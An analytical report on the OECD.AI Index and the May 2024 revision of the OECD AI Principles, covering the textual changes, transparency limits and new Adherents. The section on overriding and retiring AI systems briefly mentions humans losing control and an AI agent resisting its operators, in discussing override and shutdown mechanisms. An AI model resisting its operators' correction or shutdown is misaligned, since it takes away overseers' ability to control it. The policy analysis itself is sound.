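The OECD.AI Index, which combines many indicators of national AI policy and capacity, is the most direct answer to the request for benchmarking. The OECD planned for the Index to draw on all ten Principles, cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review (OECD, *AI Index* page). But the expert group for the Index only started work in September 2023, seven months before the committee completed the review. The OECD (2026) announced the technical paper on 19 February 2026.

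The finished Index is narrower than planned. It has 28 indicators, arranged under the five recommendations to governments, and compares OECD member countries (OECD, 2026). It has no separate section for the five values-based principles and leaves out the eight Adherents that are not OECD members.

To build the Index, the OECD first puts data from different sources into a consistent form and estimates missing values. It then converts the indicators to a common scale, because they use different units, such as money and numbers of researchers. Finally, it weights the indicators and combines them.

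Each of these steps involves a judgement that can move a country up or down. If a government has no comparable figure for an indicator, an estimate is used instead. A country with excellent research and little support for displaced workers will rank higher or lower depending on how much weight each gets. One comparison of seven leading indexes of AI readiness and governance found an average correlation of less than 50% between them, partly because they define AI differently. Small differences in rank probably mean very little, and a country's change over several editions would be more informative if the method stayed the same.

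A more basic difficulty is that the OECD wants the Index to measure both national AI capabilities and how far governments have implemented the Recommendation. These overlap, but a rich country with large technology companies may have plenty of computing power and skilled workers whatever its government does. A poorer country could follow the Recommendation closely and still score low on capability. To judge implementation, readers would have to look at the indicators of government action separately.

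Even so, the Index is a clear improvement on counting initiatives. It uses the same indicators for every country it covers, and a second edition could show change from a known starting point, which the committee could not do in 2024. Its main limitation is its focus on the five recommendations to governments, which the OECD states openly. This choice is understandable because research, computing capacity and skills are easier to measure than fairness or accountability. But governments had told the OECD that the values-based principles were harder to implement, and the OECD still has no comparable benchmark for them.

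The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an independent research and advocacy group, also assesses countries' AI policies, using democratic values as its standard. In its overview of 2024, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* highlights the Council of Europe's AI convention, the EU's AI Act and countries' use of UNESCO's readiness assessment for ethical AI. These are closer to the concerns of Principles 1.1 to 1.5 than the OECD's 28 indicators are. But treaties and laws are still government commitments, and adopting them doesn't show how a country's public bodies and companies behave.

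## From the report's proposals to the revised text of May 2024

The Digital Policy Committee approved the revised Recommendation on 4 April 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 19 April the European Commission sent the text to EU governments. The report that gives the reasons for the revision is dated 24 April, and ministers adopted the new text on 3 May.

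The report's date alone doesn't prove much, because delegates must have worked on earlier drafts. But by mid-March, more than a month before that date, negotiators had already put the OECD's "proposed revised definition" of an AI system's lifecycle into the Council of Europe's AI convention, so part of the new wording was settled by then.

The OECD's background notes to the Recommendation say that the Council made the revision "on the basis of" the 2024 Report. This is a fair description of the formal procedure, since ministers had the report before them when they voted. But it also suggests that the committee reached its findings before it drafted amendments, which fits the dates poorly. The committee almost certainly drafted the review and the revision together. This was practical because the same delegates were responsible for both and the Council meets at ministerial level only once a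 year.

When the committee wrote in the report that a Principle "could benefit from" an addition, it was often describing wording it had already agreed on. A close match between the proposals and the adopted text is therefore weak evidence that the findings led to the changes. The report is more useful for understanding the committee's reasons and for identifying the few places where the adopted text differs from the proposals.

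### The main changes

The table compares the OECD text in force until May 2024, the committee's proposals and the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). "Information integrity" means people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and varied information. "Responsible business conduct" is the OECD's term for companies identifying and addressing harm connected with their operations and supply chains.

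| Subject | Old wording | Proposal and reason | Adopted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (1.2) | In the text but not the heading, "Human-centred values and fairness" | Name it in the heading, as a leading concern about generative AI | Heading ends "including fairness and privacy" |
| Misinformation and disinformation (1.2) | None | Mention them, because convincing synthetic content can distort public debate and threaten democracy | AI actors should address both where AI amplifies them, while respecting freedom of expression |
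| Misuse (1.2) | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | Cover misuse and unintended uses, because people can repurpose AI systems | Safeguards also cover "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" |
| Harmful systems (1.4) | None | Make it possible to override, repair or retire them, given concern about losing control of AI | Mechanisms for this should exist "as appropriate" |
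| Information integrity (1.4) | None | Protect it, because generative AI can spread false content | Mechanisms to strengthen it "where technically feasible" |
| Traceability and risk management | Under 1.4, on safety | Move to 1.5, because they matter for all the values-based principles | Under 1.5, on accountability |
| Responsible business conduct (1.5) | In the preamble only | Add it, because AI is spreading across the economy | AI actors should adopt it, co-operating with suppliers and users "as appropriate" |
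| Bias (1.5 and 2.1) | "Bias" in 1.4, "inappropriate bias" in 2.1 | Limit both to harmful bias, such as bias that causes discrimination | "Harmful bias" in both |
| Intellectual property and labour rights (1.5) | Not among the listed risks | Add both; generative AI had made intellectual property a much larger concern | Both listed |
| Environmental sustainability (1.1) | "Protecting natural environments" and "sustainable development" | Name it, because its importance had grown | Added to the aims |
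| Interoperable governance (2.3) | "An enabling policy environment" | Make the heading more specific and call for compatible rules | Governments should co-operate "within and across jurisdictions" on compatible rules |

Among the smaller changes, the Council added open science and open-source tools to Principle 2.1, a call for an "inclusive" ecosystem to 2.2, and social protection and the quality of public services to 2.4. It also replaced "metrics" with "indicators" in 2.5.

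Generative AI was the stated reason for four of the changes in the table, those on privacy, false information, information integrity and intellectual property. Traceability and risk management moved from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5 as a result of the OECD's own work on accountability. AI actors were previously to keep track of data and decisions so that systems would function safely, but now they should do so to be accountable for all the values-based principles, including fairness. An employer using AI to sort job applications therefore has a clearer reason to keep records that would show whether the system discriminated, even if it never malfunctioned.

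The word "harmful" narrows the text slightly. This is sensible in one respect, because a medical system that gives extra weight to a patient's age is statistically biased, but the weighting may be justified. However, someone now has to decide that a bias is harmful before the Principle applies, and the harm may be hard to see until the system has been in use for a while.

The adopted text also treats freedom of expression differently from the report. The committee had argued that protecting information integrity helps safeguard freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to seek and receive information. In the adopted clauses, freedom of expression limits what anyone may do against false content. This approach is more cautious, and governments worried about censorship would probably have insisted on it.

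The committee explained several changes in much more detail than the Council put into the text. Principle 2.2 now calls for a digital ecosystem that is "inclusive, dynamic, sustainable, and interoperable". The committee explained only in the report that "sustainable" includes reducing the ecosystem's carbon footprint and use of resources. It also named hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions as examples of those with whom AI actors may need to co-operate under Principle 1.5. The adopted text mentions suppliers and users but covers the rest with "other stakeholders".

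The definition of the AI system lifecycle also changed. The committee called the new version clearer but the same in substance. This is mostly right, but the new version adds the adaptation of an existing model to a specific task, so a company that only adapts models now clearly counts as an AI actor. Many companies build products by adapting a large model that another company has trained. The Council also added risk management to the definition of AI knowledge, as the committee had proposed.

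### Overriding and retiring AI systems

The new clause in Principle 1.4 grew out of discussions at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The OECD noted that a key topic there was the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. The committee then suggested that the Principle refer to mechanisms for dealing with systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", so that people could override, repair or decommission them as needed.

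The Council adopted nearly the same wording but added "safely" and "as appropriate". "Safely" matters for systems people depend on. Switching off the software that balances a power grid, for instance, could do more damage than the fault that prompted the shutdown. "As appropriate" makes the request more flexible, which is reasonable because a spam filter, for example, probably does not need an elaborate shutdown procedure. But the Council did not specify who decides what is appropriate or who should provide the mechanisms. In Principle 1.2, by contrast, it addressed the request for safeguards directly to AI actors.

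Neither the proposed clause nor the adopted one mentions loss of control. "Undesired behaviour" could mean an AI agent resisting its operators or a customer service chatbot quoting wrong prices. This breadth probably helped the clause gain agreement, since governments could support it whether or not they took the more extreme risk seriously. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the update, presents the Principles as dealing with tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios". That description fits poorly with the committee's stated reason for this clause, although the post carries a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' views.

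The OECD's background notes summarise the clause in stronger terms than the Principle uses, listing the aim that harmful systems can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned safely "by human interaction". The Principle does not include those last three words. Shavine Menaf's *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* similarly describes the mechanisms as working through human intervention.

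Under the clause as adopted, a developer could rely on a second program to shut down the first when it detects a problem. If the clause included human interaction, a person would also need to be able to step in, which is important if the worry is that humans might lose control. The Recommendation still covers human intervention, because Principle 1.2 asks for "human agency and oversight" and the Council wants the Principles read as a whole. But 1.2 gives it as an example of a safeguard, and the background notes are not part of the text ministers adopted.

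### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

For Principle 1.3, the committee proposed only "some clarifications" of what information AI actors should provide. These would cover information about AI systems in general, information for people affected by a system, and information for people harmed by its output. The adopted text includes clarifications but also adds a limit.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and the system's output leads it to refuse one. Both versions have a general proviso that information should suit the context and the state of the art. Beyond that, the applicant could expect the following:

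| | Text of 2019 | Text of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the refusal | Information that makes the outcome understandable | Plain information about the data, factors, processes "and/or" logic behind it, "where feasible and useful" |
| Challenging the refusal | A challenge based on plain information about the factors and the logic | Information that makes a challenge possible |

The revised text helps the loan applicant somewhat. It covers sources of data, which the 2019 text did not mention. A refusal may well rest on a mistake in a credit record, which is much easier to challenge than the workings of a model. The revised text also no longer limits plain information to people challenging a decision, so a customer who got the loan at a high interest rate could ask for it too. AI actors should now also tell people about the capabilities and limitations of their systems.

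But the new text also gives the bank a new way to avoid explaining its decision. Under the 2019 text, the applicant was meant to be able to challenge the decision using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The bank could now answer that its model is too complex for a plain account to be feasible. It would still have to provide information that makes a challenge possible, because "where feasible and useful" does not apply to that part of the Principle. The applicant could reasonably reply that nobody can challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The bank might think that a copy of the applicant's data and the address of its complaints department were enough, and the wording doesn't settle who is right.

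The committee gave no reason for the limit in its report. A decent argument for it is that some models combine thousands of inputs in ways that even their developers can't summarise accurately, and a simple but false explanation may be worse than none. But feasibility depends partly on the bank's own choices, since it could have used a simpler model whose decisions are easy to explain. The Council did not specify whether a bank should consider this before choosing a model or may cite complexity afterwards.

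Some parliamentarians want a firmer rule, at least for employment. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presents a draft resolution that a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted in September 2026. The draft endorses the revised OECD Principles, but it invites governments to guarantee "a comprehensible explanation", human intervention and an effective legal remedy to everyone affected by seriously adverse decisions about matters such as hiring, pay and dismissal, without making feasibility a condition. The proposal would not cover a loan applicant, but it shows that some supporters of the Principles do not accept the new limit as sufficient.

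### Suggestions that did not reach the text

Some Adherents had suggested tailoring the Principles to different types of AI. Others wanted the OECD to assess how well the Principles apply to frontier models and to foundation models, which are large models on which many products are built. The Council kept one set of Principles for every AI system. Generative AI was a main reason for the revision, but the adopted text does not contain the term. It covers such systems through the word "content", which the Council had put into the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and added to Principle 1.3 in this revision.

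General wording suits a text that governments revise only every few years, because terms for particular kinds of AI quickly go out of fashion. The OECD also had some reason to think the Principles were broad enough, since it had used them as the framework for three reports on generative AI and found them relevant and comprehensive. But this mainly shows that the Principles are useful for organizing a discussion of the technology. The same sentence about risk management still applies to the developer of a frontier model and the operator of a spam filter, and each has to work out what it requires of them.

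Adherents had also mentioned the need for ways to recognise compliance and to check on developers, but the revised Recommendation has no compliance mechanism. No body inspects AI actors or hears complaints, and a government that ignores a Principle faces no penalty. *Evolving with innovation* defends the non-binding approach on the grounds that governments can adapt the Principles to national conditions at a manageable pace. Binding duties would probably have attracted fewer governments, and a penalty would be odd in a text that is not legally binding. But a voluntary text could still have included a public procedure for examining individual countries.

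Although the committee had found that governments needed to do more to monitor AI's effect on jobs and to regulate AI in the workplace, it did not propose adding either request to Principle 2.4, and the Council did not add them. Under the revised principle, governments should still support displaced workers, now including through social protection, but they are not specifically asked to count them. The committee also advised governments to assess their computing needs and draw up national plans, but in Principle 2.2 the Council only named computing infrastructure as part of the ecosystem.

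### New Adherents and the next review

The European Union prepared to adhere to the Recommendation while the revision was still a draft. Delegates from its member states examined the text on 23 April 2024 and had no reservations, according to the Council of the European Union. The Commission planned to declare the EU's adherence when ministers adopted the revision, if the member states approved and the OECD's Secretariat accepted the declaration. In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD counts 47 adhering jurisdictions, including the EU, which is one more than before the revision.

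The EU's adherence had a modest practical effect, because 24 of its 27 member states had by then adhered individually and the EU already used the OECD's definition in the AI Act. But the EU makes AI law in its own right, and by adhering it made the same political commitment as the national governments.

Saudi Arabia joined the Recommendation in June 2025. The Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes it as one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD. With the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48 Adherents. The OECD's overview page lists 47, which seems not to count Saudi Arabia.

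The Council also changed its instructions to the committee. In 2019 it had asked for practical guidance on implementation and a progress report by the end of that year. In 2024 it set no such deadline and told the committee to "develop and iterate" guidance as circumstances and priorities change. This lets the committee address new kinds of AI without reopening the Principles. The due diligence guidance that the OECD has since issued for companies is an example.

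The next report to the Council is due within five years of the revision, by 3 May 2029. After that, the committee must report at least every ten years, so the following report could come as late as 2039. The 2019 text required reports only "regularly". The Council can amend the text between reports, as it did in November 2023.
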